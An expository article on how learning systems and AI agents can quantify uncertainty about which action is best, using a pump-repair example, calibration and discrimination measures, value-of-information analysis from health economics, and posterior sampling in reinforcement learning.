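# Calibrated uncertainty about the right action: how a learner should judge its own competence before acting

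## What it means to be unsure which action is best

Most machine-learning systems predict. A spam filter estimates whether a message is spam, and a weather model estimates tomorrow's rain. Someone can later check both estimates against facts that don't depend on them. Other systems recommend or carry out an action, such as giving a patient a particular therapy, hiring a job candidate or changing a program's code. Hüllermeier (2021), in *Prescriptive Machine Learning for Automated Decision Making*, calls these models prescriptive and says that such a model should be aware of its own competence and of how certain it is about the right course of action. Research on how a model could do this draws on decision theory, the statistics of forecasting and, more recently, experiments with AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to act over many steps.

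Calibrated uncertainty is harder to achieve for actions than for predictions. A forecast can be compared with the weather that follows, but there is no "true" therapy for a patient in the same sense. Hüllermeier argues that replacing the true therapy with the best one does not help much, because to identify the best one a doctor would have to know how the same patient would have fared under every alternative. Training data at best record a situation, the action someone took and how well it worked, but not how other actions would have worked. A model also cannot simply copy the past decisions of doctors or managers, because those decisions reflect their errors and preferences.

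### The parts of a decision

Decision theory starts by separating acts, which the chooser controls, from states, which the chooser does not control but which influence the outcome. In the umbrella example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the acts are taking the umbrella and leaving it at home, the states are rain and no rain, and the outcomes are ending up wet, dry, or dry but encumbered.

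Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, sets out the version that fits a learning system. There is a state *s*, which the model cannot see, and an observation *o*, which it can. There is an action *a*, and a utility *u(s, a)*, a number for how good the result of that action is in that state. A policy is the rule that takes the model from observations to actions. For each action, the model can average the utility over the states, weighting each state by its probability given the observation:

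*U(a | o) = Σ p(s | o) · u(s, a)*, summed over the states *s*.

The action with the highest value of *U* is the best one on the evidence. Simeone shows that a model whose only objective is to maximize average utility can solve this problem separately for each observation, never needs to choose at random, and needs only the probabilities *p(s | o)* from the observation.

Now suppose a model advises the maintenance staff of a plant on a faulty pump. The fault is either minor or major, and the model sees only sensor readings. The staff can repair the pump or replace it, with these utilities:

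| | Minor fault | Major fault |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | 100 | −100 |
| Replace | 40 | 40 |

Given the readings, the probability of a minor fault is 80%. Repair then has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60, and replacement has a value of 40, so repair is best on the evidence. Replacement is what Simeone calls a "safe" action, one that never gives the top result but whose result does not depend on the state.

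### Four different doubts about one pump

A manager who asks whether the model is sure about the pump could mean any of four things.

She could be asking what state the pump is in. The answer is 80% minor, 20% major, which is a good deal of doubt.

She could be asking which action is best on the evidence. If the inputs are right, the answer is certainly repair, because it is worth 60 and replacement is worth 40. The answer is in doubt only when the inputs are uncertain. If the true share of minor faults among pumps with these readings were 60%, repair would be worth 20 and replacement would be the better choice. Hüllermeier adds that a prescriptive model often learns the utilities from data as well, so the 100 and the 40 may be as hypothetical as the 80%.

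Or she could be asking which action will prove best in hindsight, once somebody has opened the pump and seen the fault. For one pump in five, that action is replacement, by a margin of 140. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) points out that an action can be optimal under the chooser's beliefs and still do badly in reality, because those beliefs may be wrong. A manager who graded the model on whether each recommendation proved best in hindsight would mark it down on 20% of pumps, even though it had chosen correctly. The expected regret, which is the average utility lost relative to the hindsight-best action, is still a useful number. For the pump, an inspection and the table show afterwards which action was best, but nothing does so for the patient and the therapy.

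Last, she could be asking whether the repair will go well. The values in the table are for competent repairs. Suppose that whoever does the repair, human or robot, botches 15% of the minor faults, and that a botched repair is worth −100, the same as repairing a pump with a major fault. Repair on a minor fault is then worth 0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 100 = 70, and repair overall is worth 0.8 × 70 − 0.2 × 100 = 36, so replacement becomes the better choice although nothing about the pump has changed. A surgeon may have the same kind of doubt when she is sure that an operation is the right treatment but unsure whether she can perform it well.

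A competence estimate is a learner's probability that its own attempt at a task will meet a stated standard. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, define such an estimate for AI agents as the probability that an agent built on a particular model completes a particular task, given the information available when someone asks. That information may be only the task description, or it may include half-finished work or a complete solution, so the same agent can have several competence estimates for one task. They contrast this with an older measure, the probability that a model knows the answer to a question. Naming a capital city takes only recall, whereas fixing a bug takes a sequence of file edits, commands and test runs, all of which the estimate has to cover. The estimate also depends on the standard, since a repair that only has to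 last a week is easier than one that has to last a year.

### Calibration and discrimination

Whichever of these probabilities a model states, we can judge its calibration and discrimination separately. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) give the usual definition of calibration in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*: among all the cases to which a model assigns confidence *p*, a fraction *p* turn out right. Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to cases that succeed than to those that fail.

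A model can be calibrated without being able to tell which tasks it will succeed on. A model that succeeds on 35% of its tasks and always states 35% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which tasks to give it. Lin and colleagues trace this distinction to the statisticians DeGroot and Fienberg in 1983. Simeone makes the same point about predictions of the state. If 80% of the pumps in the plant have minor faults, a model that ignores the sensors and reports 80% for every pump is calibrated. But it will recommend repair every time and never identify the one pump in five that the staff should replace.

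The common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success had higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. The formula in *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) gives half credit for ties, so a constant forecast scores exactly 0.5, the same as random ranking. The formula in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), read literally, gives no credit for ties, so a constant forecast would score 0. The two formulas could therefore give very different figures for models that attach the same round number to nearly everything.

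A model can have one of the two properties without the other. Suppose it attempts 50 easier tasks and 50 harder ones, and succeeds on 30 of the easier tasks and 5 of the harder ones, for an overall success rate of 35%.

| Forecast | Stated on easier tasks | Stated on harder tasks | Calibrated | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 35% | 35% | yes | 0.50 |
| Sorted | 60% | 10% | yes | 0.77 |
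| Inflated | 95% | 80% | no | 0.77 |

The inflated forecast ranks the tasks exactly as well as the sorted one, so someone with time to check only half of the work could use either to decide which half. But nobody should use 95% in an expected-utility calculation when the true rate is 60%. In the pump case, stating 80% when the true rate is 60% overstates the value of repair by 40 and leads to the wrong action. A related standard, decision calibration, bases the requirement on the choices people make with the numbers. Real agents resemble the inflated row. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), the agents' stated confidence consistently exceeded their success rate under all three methods tried, though the scores were still somewhat useful for ranking.

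Poor calibration is easy to correct with a record of past results, but poor discrimination requires a better signal of which answers are right. Kaddour and colleagues had GPT-5.2-Codex attempt 100 programming tasks, of which it solved 35%. When they then showed the same model the finished work and asked for the probability that it was correct, the answers averaged 73%. The AUROC, which measures how well those probabilities ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones, was 0.58, with a 95% interval from 0.46 to 0.70, so the ranking may have been no better than chance. Platt scaling, which fits a simple curve from stated confidence to observed success, reduced the calibration error, the average gap between the two, from 0.42 to 0.01. It added no information about which solutions worked, because a rescaling that keeps the order of the cases doesn't change the AUROC.

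Calibration can improve without discrimination improving too. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, asking each to rate its own confidence after finishing a task. Calibration was noticeably better in the recent models. Discrimination generally improved on a benchmark of simulated customer service, but not on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors.

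Even a respectable AUROC can mislead when it is pooled across tasks, because a successful attempt may outrank a failed one merely because its task was easier. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) distinguishes recognizing which tasks are hard from recognizing which attempts at the same task went well. It has the agent try each task several times and compares only attempts at the same task, so that difficulty cancels out. A maintenance robot that is more confident about simple pumps than complicated ones would score well on the pooled measure, yet it might have no idea whether the repair it has just finished will hold. A sense of difficulty is what the robot needs to sort jobs before work starts, but deciding whether to accept a finished job requires judging how that attempt went.

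### Chance and ignorance

The 80% in the pump example could rest on very different amounts of evidence. Suppose one plant has records of 1,000 pumps with these readings, 800 of them with minor faults, while another has records of only five, four of them with minor faults. Both plants estimate 80%, value repair at 60, and should repair if they must act now. But the second plant's estimate is very uncertain, because even if the true rate were 60%, where replacement is better, a sample of five would show four or more minor faults about a third of the time.

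Researchers call uncertainty that comes from chance aleatoric and uncertainty that comes from ignorance epistemic. Hüllermeier describes the aleatoric kind as "I know it's a matter of chance" and the epistemic kind as "I don't know", and holds that a prescriptive model needs to tell them apart, which a single probability cannot do. The thesis *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) illustrates ignorance with a player choosing among roulette wheels without knowing how any of them works. By watching more spins, the player would learn a wheel's odds but not where the ball will land next.

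The textbook rule therefore defines ignorance as the uncertainty that more data would remove, and chance as the rest. More records of other pumps would make the 80% estimate more reliable, but they would never show whether this pump is among the other 20%. Yet the fault is already there, and a mechanic who opens the casing can see it. So the rule doesn't make clear whether the remaining doubt is chance or ignorance.

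*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that the textbook rule, which defines epistemic uncertainty as the kind that more training data reduces, cannot be right as it stands. In Young's construction, every training example comes from one region, where the labels are fair coin flips. In a second region, every label equals a single hidden bit. No number of examples from the first region helps a model predict labels in the second, but a single label from the second reveals all the others there. The field's standard measure counts all the uncertainty about the second region as epistemic, even though more training data would not reduce it, as the standard definition requires. Young concludes that whether an uncertainty is reducible depends on which kinds of observation somebody can make. He therefore distinguishes ignorance that more of the same data would remove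 from ignorance that only data from elsewhere would remove.

Other critics question the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty for different reasons. *Position* (2025), a paper on language-model agents, considers the error that remains when a model class is too simple for the facts. Some researchers call this error aleatoric because even unlimited data would not remove it, while others disagree because a richer class of models would. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* goes further and argues that the two terms are used for too many different quantities. It proposes starting with the decision and measuring uncertainty as the loss a chooser expects from the best available action, given the chooser's beliefs. If the task is to guess a number and the penalty is the squared error, this measure is the variance. Other penalties give other measures, so two people with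 identical beliefs but different penalties may rightly report different amounts of uncertainty. If replacing the pump were worth 100 whatever the fault, being only 80% sure that the fault was minor would not matter.

The distinction still matters because the source of a doubt affects what to do about it. Lin and colleagues note that an ambiguous request is a reason to ask the user what was meant, while a missing fact is a reason to look it up or pass the decision on. They also describe how the distinction blurs once a system can act. Noise in an unreliable tool's answer looks like chance at that step, but the agent may be able to query the tool again. The plant with five records has reason to gather more, but another record would add very little for the plant with 1,000, whose staff will have to open this pump if they want to know more about it.

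## When doubt about the best action should change what is done

If the two plants have to act immediately, both should repair the pump, even though one has 200 times as many records as the other. Health economists have a general argument for disregarding such differences, and it is the strongest case against requiring a model to estimate its confidence in its actions. *The irrelevance of inference* (Claxton, 1999) uses this argument against adopting a new treatment only when its advantage is statistically significant. A health service has to give its patients one treatment or the other, so Claxton argues that it should choose the one with the higher expected benefit, whether or not the difference is significant.

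### The case for acting on the average

The benefit here is net of cost. *Why health economists do not care about statistical significance?* (2020), a blog post that restates the argument, writes the net benefit as *K*·Δe − Δc, where Δe is the average extra health from the new treatment, *K* is what the service will pay for a unit of health, and Δc is the extra cost.

Claxton, Neumann and colleagues (2001), in *Bayesian Value-of-Information Analysis*, applied the argument to donepezil, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. The trial they relied on had followed patients for only 24 weeks, so they simulated about four years of the disease 10,000 times, drawing each uncertain input from a range of plausible values. Valuing a year of life in full health at $50,000, they found that the drug was better than no treatment by an average of $1,220 per patient, with a 32% chance that it was not worth its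 cost. A regulator who tolerated only the conventional 5% chance would reject the drug. That regulator would be choosing the option more likely to be worse, and would give up an average of $1,220 per patient, or about $1.06 billion over all the American patients the drug might serve. Claxton and his co-authors see no reason to favour current practice, because which of the two treatments came first is a "historical accident".

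Probabilities still matter in this argument. The 20% chance of a major fault already lowers the value of repair from 100 to 60, but any further doubt about whether 60 is the right figure doesn't affect the choice. According to the 2001 paper, even someone who dreads rare disasters can follow the rule by including that dread in the utilities.

In *Decision curve analysis*, Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues (2023) extend the argument to medical prediction models. Such a model estimates a patient's risk, and the doctor acts if the risk is above some threshold. In their hypothetical example, all men with a raised level of prostate-specific antigen currently have a biopsy, although only 25% have high-grade cancer. A researcher tests a model on 600 of these men. For a doctor who would order a biopsy at any risk of 10% or more, using the model is equivalent to sparing nine men in every hundred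 a biopsy without missing any more cancers, but this advantage falls just short of statistical significance. Researchers would need four or five times as many patients to have a reasonable chance of demonstrating it. For a doctor whose threshold was 5%, even 250,000 patients would probably be too few.

Vickers and his co-authors would therefore use the model now, even if the confidence interval left a clear possibility of harm, though in that case they would also collect more data. A doctor who sees a patient tomorrow can't wait for another study before choosing. They compare the doctor to a traveller choosing between two buses, one of which has reached the station in time on 70% of past trips and the other on 67%. The difference could easily be luck, but the traveller should still take the first bus, and might note how long the trip takes for future reference.

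The argument is sound for the situation it describes, but it depends on trustworthy estimates. The option with the highest estimate often leads partly by chance. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou, 2016) analyses this bias for any study that reports its most striking result. Vickers and his co-authors also concede that significance tests are useful at an earlier stage, since doctors would only compare drugs that had already shown a benefit in trials.

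### What it is worth to ask first

The more important limit is the premise that someone must choose now, from a fixed list. Often there are other options. The maintenance staff can open the pump's casing before they decide. A doctor can order a scan or begin with a treatment that she can stop, and a software assistant can ask what the user meant. Each of these actions has its own expected utility, which depends on how much the chooser still has to learn. A model that can ask therefore needs to represent its doubt even if its only aim is to maximize expected utility.

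The value of asking follows from the definitions already given. Let *a\** be the action with the highest expected utility given the observation *o*. A chooser who acts now expects

Σ *p(s | o)* · *u(s, a\*)*.

A chooser who will first learn the true state can take the best action in each state, and so expects

Σ *p(s | o)* · max*ₐ* *u(s, a)*.

Subtracting the first sum from the second gives the expected value of perfect information:

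Σ *p(s | o)* · [max*ₐ* *u(s, a)* − *u(s, a\*)*].

The term in square brackets is how much worse *a\** does in state *s* than the best action for that state, so the whole sum is the expected regret of *a\**. This equals the expected value of learning the true state before acting.

Someone with perfect information would repair the pumps with minor faults and replace those with major ones, which is worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 40 = 88. Repairing without looking is worth 60, so knowing the fault is worth 28. This equals the expected regret of repairing, because repair is the wrong action for 20% of pumps, by a margin of 140, and 20% of 140 is 28. Replacement has an expected regret of 48, which is 20 higher than repair's, and the two actions' expected utilities also differ by 20. The action with the highest expected utility always has the lowest expected regret.

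Suppose that repairing a pump with a major fault yields 30 instead of causing a disaster. Repair is then worth 86 and acting with perfect information is still worth 88, so the gain from knowing the fault falls to 2. The model is as likely as before to be right about repair. The last row of the table shows a different plant, where the model is more confident that the fault is minor, but a wrong guess floods the building.

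| Chance of a minor fault | Repair on a major fault | Repair now | Know the fault first | Gain from knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | −100 | 60 | 88 | 28 |
| 80% | 30 | 86 | 88 | 2 |
| 95% | −900 | 50 | 97 | 47 |

If opening the casing costs 10 in labour and lost output, the staff should open it in the first and third cases and go straight to the repair in the second. Asking is most worthwhile for the model with 95% confidence. A rule such as "ask whenever confidence is below 90%" would give the wrong decision in two of the three cases.

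Vickers and his co-authors suggest a shortcut for researchers who find the full calculation too complex. They can report the probability that a model is the best available strategy, and call for more research when it is only a little above one half. The first two rows count against this shortcut, because the probability that repair is best is 80% in both, but the gain from knowing differs by a factor of 14.

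Information can be worth most where two actions tie rather than where the state is most uncertain. With the original utilities, repair and replacement tie when the chance of a minor fault is 70%, and the value of knowing the fault peaks there at 42. It is only 30 when the chance is 50%, where the fault is most uncertain, because replacement is already better by a fair margin. Claxton and his co-authors similarly found that, over a horizon of 54 weeks, research on donepezil was worth most at the valuation of health where the drug and no treatment came out equal.

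### Imperfect tests and reusable answers

Real tests make mistakes, so the value of perfect information is only an upper limit on what a test is worth. A test that costs more than this is a waste, but a lower cost doesn't guarantee that the test is worth running. Suppose the staff can run a vibration test that identifies either fault correctly nine times in ten. If they repair when the result is "minor" and replace when it is "major", they can expect 80.4, so the test is worth 20.4. A test that is right only six times in ten is worth nothing. A result of "major" would lower the model's confidence in a minor fault only to 73%, still above the 70% at which the choice changes, so the staff would repair whatever the result.

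Opening a casing reveals the fault in only one pump, but research into the true share of minor faults can inform many later choices. Such research is worth more when there are few records. Suppose the staff at the plant with five records think there are two chances in three that the true share is 90%, and one in three that it is 60%. The average is still 80%. If they learned the true share, they would repair in the first case, for a value of 80, and replace in the second, for a value of 40. The average value would be about 67, a gain of nearly 7 on this pump and on every such pump in future. At the plant with 1,000 records, the gain from learning the true share is close to zero, but seeing inside the present pump is worth 28 at both plants.

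The donepezil analysis uses both ideas. Perfect information about the choice was worth $339 million for the whole population, or roughly $390 per patient. The researchers then estimated how much of that value came from each uncertain input. Learning how long the drug keeps working would be worth $270 million, compared with $38 million for learning the direct costs of care. The trial had stopped at 24 weeks, and beyond that the researchers had only the guesses of 13 clinical experts. Valuing each input separately therefore showed why a longer trial could be worth running, which an overall confidence figure would not have done.

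### When acting or waiting can't be undone

The 2001 paper's rule applies only if there are no "substantial sunk costs or irreversibilities". *Uncertainty, Evidence and Irrecoverable Costs* (Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, 2011) works out what follows when that condition fails, for decisions by NICE, the body that judges which treatments Britain's National Health Service should fund. It concludes that a treatment must be worth its cost on average to be approved outright, but that this isn't enough. NICE may do better to fund the treatment only within a research study, or to reject it for now.

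One reason is that approval commits money that nobody can get back, such as what hospitals spend on equipment and staff training. Most new treatments also cost more at first than they return, and the patient's better health makes up the difference only over years. If a later study shows that the treatment doesn't work, the health service has already paid the early costs and won't get the later gains. These costs matter only because new evidence, a price change or a better treatment could lead NICE to reverse its decision.

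Approval can also prevent the evidence from being gathered. Once a treatment is available to everyone, doctors are unlikely to think it ethical to withhold it from half the patients in a trial, and the manufacturer has little incentive to pay for the trial. Early access would benefit current patients but deprive future ones of whatever the trial might have revealed.

One of the 2011 case studies is enhanced external counterpulsation, a non-invasive treatment that relieves the symptoms of chronic angina. It only just meets a cost-effectiveness threshold of £20,000 per year of healthy life. It requires new equipment and a large upfront cost for each patient, and because the condition is chronic, patients who go without it this year can still have it later. These are reasons to wait that the average benefit alone would not reveal.

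Actions are often only partly reversible. *An Efficient Method for Computing Expected Value of Sample Information* notes that when a health service can reverse an approval only at a cost, research is worth less after approval than before it. The pump is an extreme case because once the staff have scrapped and replaced it, learning that the fault was minor is worth nothing to them.

Waiting can also do irreversible harm. The 2011 paper acknowledges that some patients may die before the research is finished, or become too ill to benefit as much. *Putting the substance in substantial evidence* weighs this harm against the benefits of research in an invented example. A two-year study would reduce the good health each patient loses to mistaken choices by 0.087 years. The 5,000 patients treated over the following ten years would gain a total of 435.5 years of good health. The delay would lose 127.4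 years, leaving a net gain of 308.1. At 500 patients a year, the findings would need to be used for about three years to make up for the delay, so the study would not be worthwhile if a better drug were likely to arrive before then.

The staff at the plant could also run the pump gently for a week, which lowers utility by 10, and repair it once the fault is clear. If waiting does no other harm, this is worth 88 − 10 = 78, which is better than an immediate repair. But if half the pumps with major faults burst during the week, at a utility of −200, waiting is worth only 54 and the staff should repair at once, so always delaying when in doubt is not a cautious policy for a model.

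These replies keep the rule of highest expected utility and add "wait for the study, then decide" to the list of actions. But they do refute the claim that doubt has no bearing on today's choice, because the value of waiting depends on how likely the evidence is to change the decision. *Population-level intervention and information collection in dynamic healthcare policy* describes a model by McCardle in which the chooser can pay a fixed cost in each period to learn more about a new technology. The best policy is to adopt the technology above one level of expected benefit, reject it below another, and keep gathering information in between. The gap between the two levels closes as the uncertainty shrinks.

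### Whether people ask when they stand to lose

Expected regret gives a rule for when a chooser should ask. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) tested whether people behave as it predicts. In their first experiment, 125 participants imagined situations such as tending a bar when a customer asks what drinks there are. They could list every drink, list only those in one of two categories (such as soft drinks or cocktails), or ask what the customer wanted. The researchers varied whether the customer was equally likely to want each category or almost certain to want a particular one, and whether the bar had four drinks or eight.

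Listing everything plays the part of replacing the pump. It always serves the customer, but at a price, and the price is higher for a long list. In the researchers' model, naming the right category is worth 1, naming the wrong one is worth 0, and a full list is worth 1 minus the effort of reciting it. Fitting the model to the answers gave an effort of 0.32 for the long list and 0.11 for the short one. The chance that the customer wanted the less likely category came out at 49% in the uncertain condition and 17% in the other. Those values imply the following expected regret for the best answer available without asking:

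| | Eight drinks | Four drinks |
|---|---|---|
| Either category equally likely | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| One category almost certain | 0.17 | 0.11 |

Doubt about what the customer wants adds nothing to the regret when there are four drinks, because the bartender may as well list them all, but it nearly doubles the regret when there are eight. Participants followed this pattern. When the list was long, they asked more often when they were unsure what the customer wanted, by 1.58 on the log-odds scale (95% interval 0.75 to 2.48). When the list was short, uncertainty made no detectable difference to how often they asked, and those who were unsure recited the whole list more often.

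The model also fitted better than versions that left out either the effort of answering or the doubt about the customer. It reproduced how often participants asked, but it did not predict some other choices well. Participants who had no reason to prefer either category tended to name the one the story mentioned last, which expected regret can't explain.

The second experiment gives weaker support. In it, 120 participants, two of whom the researchers excluded, imagined receiving an instruction and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to take each of several actions. For example, a friend might ask for a pot from "the cabinet" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. A mistake could be trivial, such as opening the wrong cabinet, or serious, such as taking a sledgehammer to the wrong door. Moving from no uncertainty to a little raised the rating for asking by about 20 points, but more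 uncertainty did not raise it further. The rating for acting directly fell by 26 points with a little uncertainty and by another 8 with more. Higher stakes raised the rating for asking by only 4.5 points, with an interval from 0.4 to 8.5.

Tsvilodub and colleagues explain this with a two-stage model in which people first decide whether they know enough to act, using a soft threshold, and only then compare the actions. That fits, but so does a simpler explanation, that people habitually ask whenever an instruction is ambiguous. Their summary, that people seek clarification in proportion to the risk of a substantial loss, is hard to reconcile with ratings that stayed flat when a third cabinet made a wrong guess more likely. They fitted the model only to the first experiment, partly because they had no common scale for a tedious answer and a broken door. Expected regret could still account for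 the flat ratings if asking a friend is almost no trouble, since even a small regret would then justify the question. Neither experiment varied how much trouble it was to ask, so the results can't show whether people weigh regret carefully or simply ask out of habit.

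## Putting a probability on each action

The pump's expected regret was easy to calculate because there were only two possible faults and the staff knew what each action was worth in either case. A model usually has to estimate those figures. In the Bayesian approach, the modeller treats the unknown quantities, such as the share of minor faults or the cost of a flood, as parameters *θ*. The model starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to their possible values, and updates it with data to get the posterior, *p(θ | data)*.

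Health economists use simulation to turn a posterior into a choice of treatment, and *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* describes the steps. A computer draws one set of parameter values from the posterior and calculates what each treatment would be worth if those values were true. After many draws, it averages the results for each treatment. The treatment with the highest average is the best choice given the evidence.

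The same draws show how often each action comes first. *Methods for Communicating the Impact of Parameter Uncertainty* reports this as the share of draws in which a treatment strategy has the highest net benefit. With unlimited draws the share becomes a probability, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of how machines learn by trial and error, writes as an integral:

*p(a)* = ∫ **1**[*a* is the best action if *θ* is true] · *p(θ | data)* d*θ*.

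The term in bold is 1 when the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. This probability of optimality leaves out how much better or worse the action is than the alternatives, though it seems the obvious measure of a model's confidence in an action.

Suppose the posteriors for the values of options A and B are independent normal distributions with means of 10 and 8, each with a standard deviation of 5. A's value minus B's is then normal, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²) = 7.07. The probability that this difference is positive, and so that A is better, is Φ(2/7.07) = 0.61, where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given point. The expected regret of choosing A is 7.07 × φ(2/7.07) − 2 × 0.39 = 1.9, where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. The expected regret of choosing B is 3.9.

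| Mean of A and B | Standard deviation of each | Correlation | Chance that A is best | Expected regret of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 8 | 5 | 0 | 0.61 | 1.9 |
| 100 and 80 | 50 | 0 | 0.61 | 19 |
| 10 and 8 | 1 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| 10 and 8 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.2 |

In the last row, the options' values are as uncertain as in the first, but they rise and fall together, as they might if both depended on the price of electricity. Most of the uncertainty then has no effect on which option is better. A simulation captures this only if it computes both values from the same draw of *θ*.

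### When the likeliest winner is the wrong choice

For two options with normal posteriors, the one with the higher mean is also more likely to be best. The pump is different because the possible gain and loss from choosing repair are unequal. Repair is worth 60 more than replacement when the fault is minor and 140 less when it is major. If the chance of a minor fault is 60%, repair is better for 60% of pumps, but it is worth 20 on average and replacement is worth 40. Whenever the chance of a minor fault is between 50% and 70%, repair is more likely to be best but is still the wrong choice.

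The probability that an action is best also depends on how finely someone divides the list of actions. If the chance of a minor fault is again 80%, and any of five mechanics could do the repair with only trivial differences between them, each mechanic's repair might be best for 16% of pumps, compared with 20% for replacement. A model that chose the action most likely to be best would replace every pump and lose 20 each time.

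*Optimal Cost Effectiveness Decisions* shows similar effects in a comparison of several treatments whose values are jointly normal. The treatment with the highest expected value may never be the one most likely to be best. The value of perfect information can also rise while the chance of a wrong decision falls, as it did for the pump that could flood the building.

Despite these problems, medical studies often plot the probability that each treatment is best. *Cost-effectiveness of switching to S-1 after fluoropyrimidine-induced hand-foot syndrome or cardiovascular toxicity* does so for bowel-cancer patients who suffer side effects from chemotherapy. If a health service will pay nothing for an extra year of healthy life, the cheapest strategy is always the most likely to be best. For patients on one drug combination, other strategies become more likely to be best once the service will pay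 about €60,000 a year. *Limitations of acceptability curves for presenting uncertainty in cost-effectiveness analysis* (2007) objects that such curves can look the same for very different distributions of cost and benefit, just as the first two rows of the table look the same for different distributions. Alarid-Escudero, Enns and colleagues (2019), in *“Time Traveling Is Just Too Dangerous” But Some Methods Are Worth Revisiting*, prefer to plot each strategy's expected loss, which is its expected regret. Likewise, a model that reports 61% for option A would do better to include the expected regret of 1.9.

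The probability can also express doubt about which policy is better or about which action is best for a particular pump. The staff at the plant with five records gave a two-thirds probability to a 90% share of minor faults, which favours repair, and a one-third probability to a 60% share, which favours replacement. If *θ* is only the share, the probability of optimality for repair is 67%. If *θ* also includes the fault in the pump on the bench, the probability is 80%, the overall chance that the fault is minor. At the plant with 1,000 records, repair is almost 100% likely to be the better policy, but the probability that it will prove best for this pump is still 80%. Because this second figure is the same at both plants, a manager who hears only "80% sure" can't tell which plant it came from.

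### Choosing at random in order to learn

Posterior sampling, also known as Thompson sampling, chooses actions according to these probabilities. The learner draws one set of parameter values from its posterior and takes the action that would be best if those values were true. It then observes the result and updates the posterior before choosing again. It doesn't need to calculate the probability that each action is best, because if an action is best in 39% of draws, the learner takes it 39% of the time.

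Posterior sampling is a poor rule for a single decision. A learner that used it to choose between A and B would take B 39% of the time and get 9.2 on average, while taking A would yield 10 on average. The benefit comes from later decisions. Suppose one try is enough to reveal an option's true value, and A has turned out to be worth 9. A greedy learner, which always takes the option with the highest estimate, will stay with A forever because B's estimate is 8. Yet there is a 42% chance that B is better. Trying B once would yield 1 less than taking A on average, but knowing B's value would improve every later choice by 1.5 on average. A learner that uses posterior sampling has a 42% chance of trying B in each round until it does.

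*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) contrasts posterior sampling with a common alternative that usually takes the greedy action and otherwise picks any action at random. The random picks waste trials on actions that the data have almost ruled out. Under posterior sampling, an action gets fewer trials as its chance of being best shrinks.

Russo and Van Roy (2013), in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*, proved that this approach works well under broad conditions. With *K* actions and *T* rounds, the total expected regret is at most a constant times √(*KT* log *T*), so the average regret per round falls towards zero. Their proof connects posterior sampling to optimistic methods, which take the action with the highest value that is still plausible. They also show that if no possibility is more than three times as likely as the learner's prior implies, its expected regret is at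 most three times what it would be if the prior were correct. This guarantee doesn't apply if the prior rules out something true. When nobody can defend a particular prior, the learner can use a set of probabilities instead.

### Sticking to one guess over many steps

Many tasks require a sequence of actions, each of which affects what the learner can do next. *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (Osband, Van Roy and Russo, 2013) studies learners that face such a task repeatedly, in episodes of fixed length. At the start of each episode, the learner draws one complete model of the environment from its posterior. It works out the best policy for that model and follows it until the episode ends.

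Their analysis uses the fact that, given what the learner knows at the start of an episode, the true environment and the sampled one have the same distribution. The best achievable result in the true environment therefore has the same expected value as the result the learner predicts for itself in the sampled one, so the learner's expected regret equals the average gap between what it predicts for its chosen policy and what that policy earns. The learner can observe how its own policy performs, even though it can't observe the best policy directly, and the gap shrinks as its model improves.

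*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) gives an example that shows why the learner should keep the same guess throughout an episode. A learner starts at the left end of a chain of states. At any point it can leave with zero reward or move one state to the right for a tiny negative reward. The last state has a reward of either +1 or −1, with equal probability, and the learner won't know which until it gets there. The only sensible plans are to leave at once or to go all the way.

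At each state, considered on its own, there is a 50% chance that moving right is the best action. A learner that draws again at every state would leave half the time at each one. If the chain takes ten moves, this learner would reach the end in one attempt in 1,024. Almost half of its attempts would stop partway, which is wrong whatever the reward is. A learner that draws once per episode would reach the end in two attempts on average.

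To capture this, Tarbouriech and colleagues define optimality for a state and an action together. The pair is optimal if a learner that had taken the best action at every earlier step would reach that state and the action is the best one there. The resulting policy takes action *a* in state *s* with probability

*P*(*a* is best in *s* | the best actions lead to *s*).

In the chain, this probability is 50% for the first move and 100% for every later one, because the best actions lead past the first state only if the reward is +1. Tarbouriech and colleagues also prove that posterior sampling, averaged over its random draws, visits each state and action exactly as often as this definition requires.

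### The dispute over reinforcement learning as inference

"Reinforcement learning as inference" is another way to attach probabilities to actions. Researchers add a variable to each step of a task that records whether the step was optimal, and they make the probability that it was optimal proportional to the exponential of the reward. They then assume that every step was optimal and use Bayes' rule to infer which actions the learner probably took. In simple cases, each action has a probability proportional to exp(*β* × value), a formula known as softmax, in which *β* controls how strongly the learner favours the better actions.

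*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the method as "computation, not statistical inference". The method's advantage is that any technique for approximate inference can be adapted to find good policies. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) argue in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* that the weights generally have little to do with each action's probability of being best, even though the method's vocabulary of posteriors and optimality suggests that they are those probabilities. Their reason is that the formula uses only the average value of each action and leaves out how uncertain that average is.

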